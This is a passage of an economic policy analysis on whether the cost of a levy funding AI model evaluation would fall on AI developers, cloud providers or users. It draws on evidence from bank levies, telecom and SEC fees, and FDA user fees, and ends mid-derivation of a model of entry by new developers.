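Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2013), in *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power*, used this gap to estimate who bore the levy. They compared interest rates at large and small commercial banks from March 2008 to September 2012, using confidential data from the Hungarian central bank. Relative to small banks, large banks raised rates on existing home loans by 1.08 percentage points for those in Hungarian forints and 0.57 points for those in foreign currency. The researchers found no significant increase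 in rates on new home loans or small loans to businesses.

Hungarian banks could raise prices for existing borrowers more easily than for new ones, who could still compare offers. The banks could change the interest rate on a household's loan without its consent, and they charged high fees for early repayment. A borrower who did switch had no protection against the new bank raising the rate too.

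The estimates look too large, however. The levy on large banks was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the levy on small ones, yet the large banks' overall margin (interest and fees received minus interest and fees paid, as a share of assets) rose by 0.84 points a year relative to the small banks' margin. If the levy caused all of this rise, the pass-through rate was above 2. When Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk added cooperative banks to the comparison, the effect on the margin fell to about 0.24 points and the effects on existing home loans fell to 0.57 and 0.44 points. The financial crisis may have affected large and small banks differently. In the published version, Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2017) say only that banks are "likely" to have shifted the levy to households, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the assumption of parallel trends.

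The way the levy was first calculated also makes it hard to explain why banks charged existing borrowers more. The government presented the levy as temporary and based it on each bank's assets in 2009, so a bank's bill didn't rise when it made another loan. In the simple theory, such a levy has no effect on interest rates. Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk argue that banks soon expected the levy to become permanent and the government to update the base. Or banks may always have been able to charge existing borrowers more, and used the levy as an occasion to do so.

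Evidence from other European countries supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. Kogler, in *On the Incidence of Bank Levies*, studied banks in 23 EU countries from 2007 to 2013 and found that levies raised lending rates, especially in markets that a few banks dominated. Banks with plenty of capital passed on less of the levy. The study's main weakness is that it covers the financial crisis and the euro debt crisis, when lending rates were changing for many other reasons.

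Kogler also found that levies raised the interest that banks pay to depositors. Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer (2016) found that banks affected by the German levy paid more on deposits too, and lent less. That levy began in 2011 at only 0.02 to 0.04 percent of the liabilities it covered. It excluded customers' deposits, so a bank could reduce its bill by replacing other borrowing with deposits, but would have to offer savers more interest to attract them. A levy can therefore make some customers better off if it exempts part of the business.

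The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) found no evidence that banks had passed Australia's Major Bank Levy on to mortgage borrowers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *ACCC Residential Mortgage Price Inquiry Final Report*. The levy started in July 2017 and takes 0.06 percent a year of certain liabilities from banks with more than A$100 billion in total liabilities. Only five banks were large enough to be charged, according to Bright Law's *ACCC Residential Mortgage Price Inquiry Report*. The government had the ACCC monitor those banks' mortgage prices from May 2017 to June 2018.

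The ACCC's inquiry could easily have missed banks passing the levy on to mortgage borrowers. Full pass-through would have added A$225 a year to a mortgage of A$375,000. *Mortgage pricing not strongly competitive*, an interim ACCC release, used a loan of that size to show what existing customers lose by staying put. A new borrower whose rate was 0.32 percentage points lower saved about A$1,200 in the first year, more than five times that A$225. Banks also had a lot of discretion over individual rates, and the ACCC called their pricing opaque in *Lack of transparency stifles mortgage price competition*. The five banks also knew that officials were watching, and told them they had made no specific decision to adjust mortgage prices because of the levy. One had considered whether it could pass the cost on to customers and suppliers over various periods.

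Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (2024) nevertheless assumed that banks would pass on 75 percent of an increase in the levy. It reasoned that banks eventually build a permanent, predictable charge into the prices of loans, deposits and other services. This doesn't contradict the ACCC, which looked at one product over about a year. But the 75 percent is an assumption for estimating revenue, not a measurement.

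### Levies that customers can see

US telephone companies and stockbrokers often list their levies as a separate line on the customer's bill, so they look like the clearest cases of companies passing the full cost of a levy on to customers.

The Universal Service Fund subsidizes telecommunications for rural areas, schools, rural clinics and poor households. Companies that provide telecommunications pay in a percentage of their interstate and international revenue, and the percentage changes every quarter with the fund's needs. They may recover the money through a line on the customer's bill but don't have to, according to *Universal Service*, a guide from USAC, which administers the fund. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contributor recovery of universal service costs from end users* limits that line to the official percentage of the interstate part of the bill. If the rate were 30 percent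 and the interstate part were $20, the company could list at most $6. Since April 2003, the FCC, the federal communications regulator, has prohibited companies from marking up the line.

Even a line on the bill for the full $6 doesn't prove that the customer bears $6. Without the levy, the company might have charged $20, or it might have charged $22 because it didn't need to keep its total price down. In the second case the customer bears only $4. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Universal Service Program* (2012) states that subscribers pay for the fund through higher prices. This is very plausible, since every telephone company has to contribute and customers can't avoid the levy by switching. But the statement describes how the system works and doesn't estimate a pass-through rate.

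*NTCA-USF Study* (Williams and Zhao, 2020), a report for a telecommunications trade group, estimated that requiring broadband companies to contribute as well would add a surcharge of 80 cents a month to broadband, offset by a reduction of 76 cents on voice service. Only 0.92 percent of the subscribers surveyed said they would cancel, according to Telecompetitor's *Expanding USF Contribution Base Wouldn't Hurt Broadband Adoption*. If demand is that insensitive to price, companies could pass on almost all of the levy. However, people's answers about a hypothetical bill are a poor guide to how they respond to a real one.

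Stockbrokers collect a much smaller charge. Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to recover its annual budget through a fee on sales of shares and options. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body pay the SEC and collect the money from brokers. Brokers who can pass the fee on to customers typically do, and show it on each trade confirmation, according to *The Section 31 Fee Rollercoaster* (2026), an analysis by the US stock exchange IEX. A customer who sells $10,000 of shares pays about 21 cents at the current rate.

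The SEC sets this rate by dividing a fixed cost by expected sales. For fiscal year 2026, it had to recover an appropriation of $2.149 billion and expected about $104 trillion of sales in the rest of the year, so it set the fee at $20.60 per million dollars. A rate calculated this way can change abruptly. The SEC (2025) cut it from $27.80 per million to zero on May 14, 2025, because it expected to have collected its full budget for the year by then. The $20.60 rate, which the SEC (2026) announced in February 2026, took effect on April 4.

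IEX used these two changes to test whether the fee affects trading costs beyond the charge itself. It measured the spread, which is the gap between the prices at which dealers offer to buy and sell, on three heavily traded funds. Spreads narrowed when the fee fell to zero and widened even more when it returned. After the fee returned, trading in exchange-traded funds also fell relative to trading in individual companies' shares, generally most for funds with expensive shares.

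Even this tiny fee can matter to dealers with thin margins. On a fund share priced at $600, the fee is about 1.2 cents, and dealers in the most popular funds often work with a spread of only a cent or two. A dealer that trades on its own account has no customer to bill, so it recovers the fee by quoting a wider spread. Investors can therefore pay part of the levy without seeing it on a trade confirmation.

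IEX only compared spreads before and after each change, and it published the analysis to argue for a different way of setting the fee. Markets were also calming down in May 2025 after a turbulent April, which would have narrowed spreads anyway. Matheson (2014), in *The Effect of a Low-Rate Transaction Tax on a Highly Liquid Market*, had more changes to study, because the SEC altered the rate 15 times between 2001 and 2010. But the study measured the fee's effect on trading volume and volatility and didn't estimate how brokers and investors share the cost.

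### Prescription drug fees

US drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. For fiscal year 2027, a company owes $4,600,753 for each drug application with clinical data and an annual fee of $416,857 for each approved product, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. According to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026), different strengths of a drug can count as separate products, up to five per application, and the annual fees supply 80 percent of fee revenue.

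Both fees are lump sums, because neither depends on how many pills the company sells, so in theory they shouldn't change the price of an approved drug.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the fees drug makers pay to the FDA raise drug prices. *FDA User Fees* (2023), a research review by ASPE, the US health department's policy office, found no papers linking the fees to high prices for brand-name drugs. It found two studies of generic drug fees, which concluded that an early version of the fees had burdened small firms or discouraged new ones, but neither examined prices directly.

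ASPE argues that the fees are too small to drive pricing decisions. They came to about 0.2 percent of US spending on prescription drugs in 2021, and ASPE estimates that they make up about 1 percent of the cost of developing a new drug, including the cost of failures and of tying up money. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that pass-through was zero. If companies had recovered every dollar from patients and insurers, drug prices would have been only 0.2 percent higher, a difference too small for any study to separate from everything else that affects prices.

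Drug companies also agreed to the fees in exchange for faster reviews, which allowed them to start selling their drugs sooner. A 2008 study by Philipson and colleagues, which ASPE summarizes, estimated that manufacturers gained between $8.60 and $13 for every dollar they paid. So although the companies are legally required to pay the fees, the arrangement probably made them richer. New York's assessment offers AI developers no similar benefit, because they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

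### Base, competition and visibility

Across these industries, researchers found price increases mainly where a levy grew with the business a firm did.

| Charge | Levy base | Separate line for the customer? | Evidence on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | Revenue | Sometimes | Amazon passed on roughly the whole tax in most countries studied |
| Hungarian bank levy | Assets, at first fixed at their 2009 level | No | Higher rates for existing home borrowers only |
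| Australian bank levy | Certain liabilities | No | No sign of pass-through to mortgages |
| Universal Service Fund | Interstate and international revenue | Usually optional | Companies may bill the full amount; true incidence unclear |
| Section 31 fee | Value of securities sold | Typically | Brokers bill customers; spreads may widen too |
| Drug user fees | Applications and approved products | No | No measured effect |

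This is weak support for the theory that firms bear lump-sum charges themselves. The drug fees are the only true lump sum in the table, and their effect on prices would be undetectable even if companies passed on every dollar.

Amazon's response is more informative about revenue levies. In the example of a monopolist with linear demand, the seller passes on well under half of such a levy. Even a seller with a very thin margin would raise its price by at most about 1.5 percent in response to a 3 percent tax. The estimated price increases in France and Spain are about 2.5 percent, which fits better with close competition or constant-elasticity demand, though the margins of error are too wide to exclude the linear case. Still, Amazon's record offers little support for choosing a revenue base in the expectation that a dominant firm will absorb the levy.

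The evidence on competition seems to contradict the rule that more competitors mean more pass-through. Kogler found higher pass-through where a few banks dominated the market, and in Hungary the borrowers with the least choice paid the most. One reason is the shape of demand. If demand has constant elasticity, as Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk's model assumes, pass-through is above 1 when there are few banks and falls toward 1 as more enter. The other reason is that banks paid different levy rates. A large Hungarian bank that raised its interest rates on new loans risked losing customers to small banks that paid less than a third of its levy rate, but it ran no such risk with borrowers who couldn't leave.

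Amazon's results in Italy may have a similar explanation. Its share of the Italian market was below 18 percent in 2020, compared with 22 percent in Spain, and Italy was the only one of the four countries where the number of merchants on Amazon's site rose significantly after the tax. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that Amazon absorbed much of the tax there to attract merchants. In general, how much a levy raises prices depends less on the number of sellers than on whether customers can easily switch to one that owes less.

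Showing a tax to customers affects prices less than the announcements suggest. Amazon's price lists eventually mentioned the British and French taxes but never the Spanish one, yet its Spanish fees rose by about as much as its French fees. The Spanish increase came six months late, when Amazon published its next price list. Listing the charge separately does make it easier for a firm to raise prices without annoying customers, because the firm can blame the government. It also makes the charge easier for outsiders to track. Where prices are negotiated and secret, as with Australian mortgages, it can be impossible to tell who paid a small levy.

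None of these cases fully matches an evaluation levy. Digital services taxes have the most similar targets, since they fall on a handful of large technology firms and exempt smaller competitors, but their rates are far higher. In the earlier example of a $10 million office and $100 billion of combined revenue, New York's assessment would average 0.01 percent of revenue, a three-hundredth of the 3 percent French tax that gave Amazon good reason to change its price list. A developer would have very little reason to change its prices for so small a charge.

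The Section 31 fee is set most like New York's assessment, if the state divides its costs among developers by revenue, because both spread a regulator's budget over an industry's sales. But it is a poor guide to AI prices. Brokers sell nearly identical services at tiny margins, and their customers can't avoid the fee by switching brokers, whereas AI models differ from one another and some developers owe nothing. The Universal Service Fund is also a poor guide, because telephone customers have no exempt company to switch to.

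Drug makers have costs more like those of AI developers. They spend heavily before the first sale and then charge far more than it costs to make another pill, though running a large model costs much more than making a pill. If New York charged each large developer an equal share, the drug fees would be the closest precedent, and they provide no evidence that users would pay more. The Hungarian levy is a more useful comparison for how easily customers can switch. A business that has built its product around one developer's model may find it as hard to leave as a household with a Hungarian mortgage, while a business choosing its first model can still shop around.

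## Would AI developers, cloud companies or users bear the cost?

The evaluation levies that governments have enacted or drafted would probably be tiny compared with the revenue of the companies paying them. A levy that raised $100 million a year would match the taxpayer funding that the Great American AI Act draft would have authorized for the federal center that evaluates AI. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the center at most $10 million for fiscal year 2026, so the levy would pay for far more testing than the government does now.

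### $100 million compared with developers' revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. That was 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, as Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, noted. By the end of October its run rate, meaning recent revenue converted to a yearly figure, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) has the figure). OpenAI reported about $2 billion a month in March 2026, or $24 billion a year, according to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

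Together that is $105 billion, which I round to $100 billion, so the levy comes to 0.1 percent of revenue. The true percentage is probably lower, because OpenAI's figure is old and the total leaves out Google, Meta and xAI. If officials counted affiliates' revenue, as New York does to decide which developers are large, Google's and Meta's advertising sales would raise the total well above $500 billion and reduce the rate to below 0.02 percent.

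Accounting choices also affect how much each developer owes. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts everything customers pay cloud providers for its models as revenue and records the providers' share as a sales and marketing cost. Peterson notes that developers seem to differ on this. Suppose a customer buys $1 million of tokens through a cloud provider that keeps $200,000. A developer that counts the full $1 million would owe 25 percent more on that sale than one that counts only the $800,000 it receives.

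A person with a $20-a-month subscription pays $240 a year, and 0.1 percent of that is 24 cents. For a firm that spends $1 million a year on tokens, 0.1 percent is $1,000. The 10 percent rate that Irwin and colleagues use to illustrate their token tax, which is meant to raise general revenue, would come to $24 for the subscriber and $100,000 for the firm.

### Margins, competition and demand

The share of the 24 cents or the $1,000 that customers pay depends partly on how much developers earn on each extra token. Developers' overall profits are a poor guide to this, because they also reflect training, research and salaries. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to a headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), although Dina reports that it was profitable on an adjusted basis. OpenAI spent $34 billion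 in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either company could still earn a wide margin on each token.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Companies that host open models have to pay for computing power out of that lower price, so if a closed model cost the same to run, its developer would have a margin of around 90 percent. The real margin is probably smaller, since closed models may be larger and some hosts may be selling at a loss, but a tenfold price gap is hard to explain without wide margins on closed models.

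Economists often measure competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) found that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The lower figure is close to the score for five equal firms, for which the Cournot model with linear demand gives a pass-through rate of 5/6, or 83 percent.

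Customers with a particular task have fewer good choices. Demirer and colleagues found scores of 3,000 to 5,000 within many categories of use, including programming, health and marketing. Those scores correspond to two or three equal-sized firms and pass-through rates of roughly 67 to 77 percent. Their data come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated OpenRouter's market share at just under 1 percent, and its customers are disproportionately startups and programmers.

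Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond to prices. They compared sales of the same open-weight model across companies that hosted it at different prices, so that differences in model quality would not distort the results. They controlled for speed and for lasting differences between hosts. They found that when a host raised its price by 10 percent, customers bought about 11 percent fewer tokens from it, an elasticity of 1.11.

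This is a surprisingly weak response for identical models. A monopolist host facing a constant elasticity of 1.11 would maximize profit by charging ten times its marginal cost, which is implausible when 20 competitors may offer the same model. The estimate probably captures only the first few days of a response that grows as customers compare prices. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, so part of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers.

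The elasticity for AI use as a whole should be well below 1.11 in the short run, because customers who leave one host usually switch to another instead of giving up AI. Firms' decisions to automate also depend heavily on the large fixed costs of adopting AI, according to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, so a small change in token prices should rarely affect them. Nobody has a comparable estimate for closed models, whose prices change too rarely for this method to work.

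Evidence on switching suggests that customers stay with a developer for weeks but not for years. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms using models through Microsoft's cloud relied on a single model in any given month, and most of the rest sent over 90 percent of their use to one model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than from rivals' models. The closest substitute for a developer's model is therefore often another of its own models, which would be subject to the same levy. This gives a developer more freedom to raise prices than the Cournot model implies. But a developer's share of use on OpenRouter can rise or fall by tens of percentage points within a year, so a developer that keeps its prices too high could lose many customers when new models are next released.

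### Dividing the levy

Three cases cover most of the plausible range.

- **Low pass-through.** One developer has no close competitors, demand is linear, and the price is three times the cost of running the model. The developer passes on half of a per-token levy.
- **Middle.** Three developers compete, demand is linear, and the price is twice the running cost. They pass on three quarters.
- **High.** Three developers compete and the demand elasticity is 1 at every price. Each developer has a third of the sales, so it sets its price as a monopolist would if the elasticity were 3. The price is 1.5 times the running cost, and the developers pass on 1.5 times the levy.

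A revenue levy raises prices less, because a 0.1 percent levy acts like a 0.1 percent increase in running costs. The price increase per dollar of levy is therefore the pass-through rate multiplied by the ratio of running cost to price. That is about 17 cents in the low case (0.5 × 1/3), about 38 cents in the middle case (0.75 × 1/2) and $1 in the high case (1.5 × 2/3).

| Levy base | Who loses | Low | Middle | High |
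|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Users | $50 million | $75 million | $150 million |
| Tokens | Developers | $100 million | $50 million | None |
| Revenue | Users | $17 million | $38 million | $100 million |
| Revenue | Developers | $100 million | $75 million | $33 million |
| Lump sum | Users | None | None | None |
| Lump sum | Developers | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Where prices rise, the losses exceed the $100 million collected, because customers give up some uses that were worth more to them than they cost to provide. In the high case, a per-token levy costs developers nothing as a group. This is because, when the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same total at any price, and running costs plus the levy take the same share of that total as running costs alone did before the levy.

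The next table shows these results as yearly price increases for the two customers, first for the $100 million levy and then for a levy of $1 billion, or 1 percent of revenue. The subscription figures are calculated as if the customer were buying an average mix of tokens.

| Levy base | Case | Subscriber, $100 million levy | $1 million customer, $100 million levy | Subscriber, $1 billion levy | $1 million customer, $1 billion levy |
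|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Low | 12 cents | $500 | $1.20 | $5,000 |
| Tokens | Middle | 18 cents | $750 | $1.80 | $7,500 |
| Tokens | High | 36 cents | $1,500 | $3.60 | $15,000 |
| Revenue | Low | 4 cents | $170 | 40 cents | $1,700 |
| Revenue | Middle | 9 cents | $380 | 90 cents | $3,800 |
| Revenue | High | 24 cents | $1,000 | $2.40 | $10,000 |
| Lump sum | Any | None | None | None | None |

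The middle case fits the evidence on competition best, while Amazon's response to digital services taxes is closer to the high case. An elasticity below 1 would raise the high case further. With three firms and an elasticity of 0.5, the Cournot model gives a pass-through rate of 3. That rate is hard to believe, partly because cheap open-weight models would attract more customers as prices rose. Even at that rate, the $1 billion levy would cost the subscriber only $7.20 a year.

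A New York-style assessment split by revenue would raise prices less than the revenue rows indicate, because its total is fixed. On the revenue figures above, Anthropic would owe about 77 percent of the total, but it would pay only about 0.02 percent of an extra dollar of sales, compared with 0.1 percent under an ordinary revenue levy. OpenAI would pay about 0.08 percent. Averaged across the two firms, the incentive to raise prices would be half as strong as under the ordinary levy.

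A per-token levy would also fall unevenly on different uses. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization and 17 cents for translation. A levy of a tenth of a cent per million tokens would be 0.07 percent of the price for search engine optimization and 0.6 percent of the price for translation. Relative to price, the levy would be about eight times as heavy on translation, which uses some of the least capable models and is probably not what regulators most want to test.

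### When prices would change

Developers of closed models rarely change a model's price after release. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in only 1.8 percent of weeks, or about once a year for each model, and many leading models lose their position within a few months. A developer would therefore most likely recover a levy through the price of its next model. Closed models often launch at about the same price as their predecessors, so the developer might instead keep the same price and offer slightly less for it.

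A 0.1 percent price increase would be almost impossible to detect in this market. Du estimates that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, an average of roughly 0.3 percent a day. At that pace, the levy would delay the decline by about eight hours, and a $1 billion levy would delay it by three to four days.

Subscriptions make pass-through even harder to see. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, lists Anthropic's individual plans at $20 to $200 a month. A company is unlikely to raise the price of a $20 plan to $20.02, but it could reduce the number of messages a subscriber can send by 0.1 percent. Only subscribers who reach the limit would then bear the levy. The company could also reduce the limit for people who use its chatbot for free.

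Business customers often pay a flat fee plus a price per token, or commit to a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens. In these contracts, the token price alone may not show who bears a levy. Suppose the monopolist in the earlier example, with a running cost of $4 per million tokens, sells tokens at cost and makes its profit from flat fees. If it knew exactly what the service was worth to customers, it could collect $128 million in fees. A $2 levy would raise the token price from $4 to $6, a pass-through rate of 1. But customers would then pay only $98 million in fees, so the developer would bear the entire loss. Real developers know less about their customers and face competition, so they can't set fees this precisely. But a company that raises its token prices after a levy may still be giving larger discounts elsewhere.

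PitchBook (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of Anthropic's business comes from enterprises, many of which can negotiate. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. A customer of that size could refuse a price increase that a small firm paying list prices would have to accept.

### When a cloud provider shares the burden

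Customers can buy Anthropic's models from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues found that cloud providers charge almost exactly the same prices for closed models as the developers do, which they attribute to contracts that require uniform prices. In practice, the developer sets the price and the cloud provider takes a share of the sale. If each cloud provider set its own markup instead, the share of a levy reaching customers would be the developer's pass-through rate multiplied by the cloud provider's.

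In this arrangement, the cloud provider bears little of the levy unless its contract says otherwise, and it keeps part of any price increase, as in the earlier commission example. If the contract deducted regulatory charges before dividing the money, the provider would share the levy. For example, if the developer owed a $1,000 levy and the provider kept 20 percent of the sale, the provider would bear $200 and the developer $800 if prices did not change.

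A developer could also ask for a larger share of sales when its contract comes up for renewal. Anthropic has some bargaining power because it sells through three competing clouds, and each would lose customers if it stopped offering Claude. But the increase requested would be tiny compared with the other sums the two sides have to negotiate over.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is structured differently. Peterson reports that, under an amendment from April 2026, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap anyway, the agreement works like a lump sum, because any extra payment caused by a higher price would only bring forward money OpenAI would have owed later. If it doesn't, Microsoft's share works like a cloud provider's commission.

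The amendment also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. If Microsoft resells an OpenAI model and keeps the proceeds, a levy on OpenAI's revenue doesn't apply to the sale. A levy on every token OpenAI's models produce would apply, but OpenAI would then owe money on tokens that earned it nothing and whose price Microsoft controlled. The levy would give Microsoft no reason to raise its prices unless it had agreed to reimburse OpenAI.

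Cloud companies also invest in AI developers, so they would bear part of any levy cost that falls on the developers' owners. Demirer and colleagues note that Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Peterson reports that Anthropic's May 2026 funding round included $15 billion from large cloud companies.

### Long contracts and owned data centers

Developers' contracts with customers are much more flexible than their contracts for computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and Peterson cites reports that many of its large customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic could therefore raise most customers' prices quickly if it thought they would stay. A customer with a fixed token price would be protected until its contract expired, so under a two-year contract the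 developer would bear the levy on those sales for up to two years.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Peterson cites an earlier Reuters report that about 80 percent of at least $518 billion in commitments couldn't be canceled or was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. A levy that reduces Anthropic's profit won't lead suppliers with contracts like these to lower their prices.

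These commitments also affect how much of the levy users bear. If Anthropic has paid for chips that would otherwise be idle, an extra token costs it almost nothing. A revenue levy then gives it almost no reason to raise prices, but a per-token levy still does. If all the chips are in use, supply is fixed and Anthropic bears either levy. Users would bear more of the levy when Anthropic decided how much new capacity to buy, because the levy would make each additional data center slightly less profitable.

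A developer that owns its cloud, such as Google, has the same incentives once it has built its data centers, but they differ when it expands. A developer that rents pays the cloud provider's profit margin, while Google pays only for the chips, buildings and electricity. If serving a million tokens costs the renter $5 and the owner $3, a 1 percent revenue levy has the same effect on prices as raising the renter's cost by about 5 cents and the owner's by about 3 cents. The renter would want a larger price increase, but competition with the owner would make it harder to charge.

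The gap would be much wider if lawmakers taxed purchases of computing power instead of developers' revenue. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so OpenAI would be heavily exposed to such a tax. A company running models in its own data centers doesn't buy that computing power. Faivre and Cen warn that large firms could build data centers to avoid the tax. They suggest taxing internal use as well, which would require a charge per unit of computing because internal use has no sale price.

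A levy on Anthropic would both help and hurt Google. If Anthropic raised its prices in response, Google would gain some customers for its own models, but it would lose some sales of Claude through its cloud, and its stake in Anthropic would be worth slightly less.

### Shareholders, staff, suppliers and taxpayers

A levy on an AI developer ultimately falls on people, starting with the company's shareholders. Suppose Anthropic paid $77 million of the $100 million levy every year forever and recovered none of it. At the 15 percent discount rate Peterson uses in his main valuation, those payments would be worth about $510 million today, or 0.05 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026. Most of this loss would fall on whoever owned the shares when investors learned of the levy, since later buyers would pay less for them.

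Employees with shares would lose in the same way. Developers would find it harder to cut the salaries of AI researchers, who could leave for a competitor, including one too small to owe the levy. Workers with fewer alternatives, such as contractors who label data or answer customers' questions, would be more exposed to pay cuts. But a levy this small is unlikely to affect wages much.

Chip makers and data center builders would lose sales only if people used AI less. In the middle case, a per-token levy raises prices by 0.075 percent, so with an elasticity of demand of 1, use falls by about the same percentage. The long contracts would delay even that effect on suppliers.

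Developers could pay part of the levy by cutting research. In simple theory, a lump-sum levy doesn't change which projects are worth funding, but a company that struggles to borrow may cut good projects anyway. The largest developers don't seem to be in that position. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Peterson cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to use $278 billion more cash than it generates from 2026 to 2030, or about $56 billion a year. Its $23 million share of the levy would increase that annual shortfall by 0.04 percent.

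A levy may reduce a developer's own safety work more than its research as a whole. If executives treat the levy as part of the safety budget, they might pay for outside testing by hiring fewer internal testers. The levy would then add less safety work than the amount collected suggests. There is no evidence yet on whether developers would do this, but regulators could check by asking them to report their safety spending before and after a levy began.

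Taxpayers would probably bear part of the cost too. US companies can generally deduct regulatory fees, but not fines, from their taxable income. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, profitable developers that absorbed a $100 million levy would save $21 million in tax, so federal taxpayers would cover about a fifth of a levy that New York collected for its own office. Developers with tax losses would save nothing until they had taxable profits.

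Passing the levy on to business customers doesn't eliminate this cost, because they can deduct their larger AI bills. In the middle case with a revenue levy, the firm spending $1 million on tokens would pay about $380 more and save roughly $80 in federal tax. The $20 subscriber couldn't deduct the extra 9 cents if the subscription was for personal use.

### Which users would pay more

Two recent papers on AI taxes raise the concern that the cost could fall on users who can least afford it. Irwin and colleagues compare a token tax to a tariff, whose cost companies may pass on to consumers. In the worst case, they write, higher prices would exclude people whose budgets are already stretched and widen the digital divide. They also expect reduced use to cause some loss to society beyond the money collected. Faivre and Cen write that a tax could be regressive if its cost shifted to lower-income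 users or to small companies that build products on other firms' models. They also think large AI firms might lobby for a tax design that shifts the cost to these groups.

These concerns are weak objections to a levy that adds cents to a yearly subscription, though they make sense for a 10 percent tax. They are stronger for small companies, because large customers can negotiate their way out of an increase. But even a small company that spends $10,000 a year on tokens would pay only $15 more in the worst case above.

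Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, but this could increase the burden on households. If consumers accounted for 20 percent of the $100 billion in revenue, officials would need a rate of 0.5 percent on sales to consumers to raise $100 million. The subscriber's full share would rise from 24 cents to $1.20, while the firm spending $1 million on tokens would owe nothing on them. A regulator paying for tests of frontier models has little reason to exempt businesses, because they also use the models and benefit from the tests.

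Faivre and Cen also explain why lawmakers sometimes want users to bear a tax. If each use of a product causes harm, a higher price reduces the harm by reducing use. A tax on data centers' electricity might work this way, by leading developers to save power or users to ask fewer questions. But for harms that arise when a developer builds or releases a model, Faivre and Cen favor charging that activity directly. Much of the risk that evaluators test for arises this way. Making a student's chatbot subscription more expensive would do almost nothing to reduce that risk, so there is little benefit in passing an evaluation levy on to users.

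When a business uses a model inside its own product, its customers may bear part of the levy too. Suppose a company sells legal research software and tokens make up a third of its costs. In the middle case, a $100 million per-token levy raises token prices by 0.075 percent and the company's costs by 0.025 percent. If the company passed on the full increase, a law firm paying $10,000 a year for the software would pay $2.50 more. Larger increases in AI prices could also affect workers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) presents a model in which workers displaced by AI can see their real wages fall when AI is cheap, and fall again if companies with market power then raise its price.

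Irwin and colleagues recommend that AI researchers and economists estimate pass-through with agent-based models, computer simulations in which many artificial buyers and sellers follow set rules and react to one another. These models would examine whether companies that rely on AI are sensitive to token prices, and how consumers respond when services that people used to provide become more expensive. Nobody has yet published such a model for an AI levy.

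A simulation would help trace a levy through several layers of contracts, but its results would depend on assumptions about how customers respond to prices, and researchers don't know this for closed models. Developers could find out by offering randomly chosen customers different prices for a few months. Outside researchers would have to wait for a levy large enough to affect prices, or study other cost changes, such as a new cloud contract that changes one developer's costs but not its rivals'.

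## Would a levy keep new developers out?

A levy too small to change prices could still change which companies compete. A fixed charge of $25 million a year would take 2.5 percent of revenue from a developer with $1 billion in sales, but 0.03 percent from Anthropic at its October run rate. Founders of the smaller company would have to subtract the charge from their expected profit, so a fixed charge seems to favor incumbents.

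The argument is much weaker if officials divide the bill by revenue, because a company with 1 percent of the industry's revenue owes only 1 percent of the bill. New York hasn't said which method it will use, but its revenue threshold means a new company would owe nothing at first. Investors would still count the payments it might owe later, but they would discount them. At a rate of 15 percent, three years without the levy cuts its cost in today's money by about a third, and a company that fails early never pays it.

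### The levy and the cost of entry

The Cournot model gives a rough idea of how many firms a fixed levy would keep out. With n identical developers and the same customers and running costs as before, each developer earns a margin of 16/(n + 1) dollars per million tokens. Its sales, in trillions of tokens, are the same number, so its annual profit before fixed costs is (16/(n + 1))² million dollars. Suppose each developer also spends K million dollars a year on developing models. Firms keep entering until that profit falls to K, which happens when

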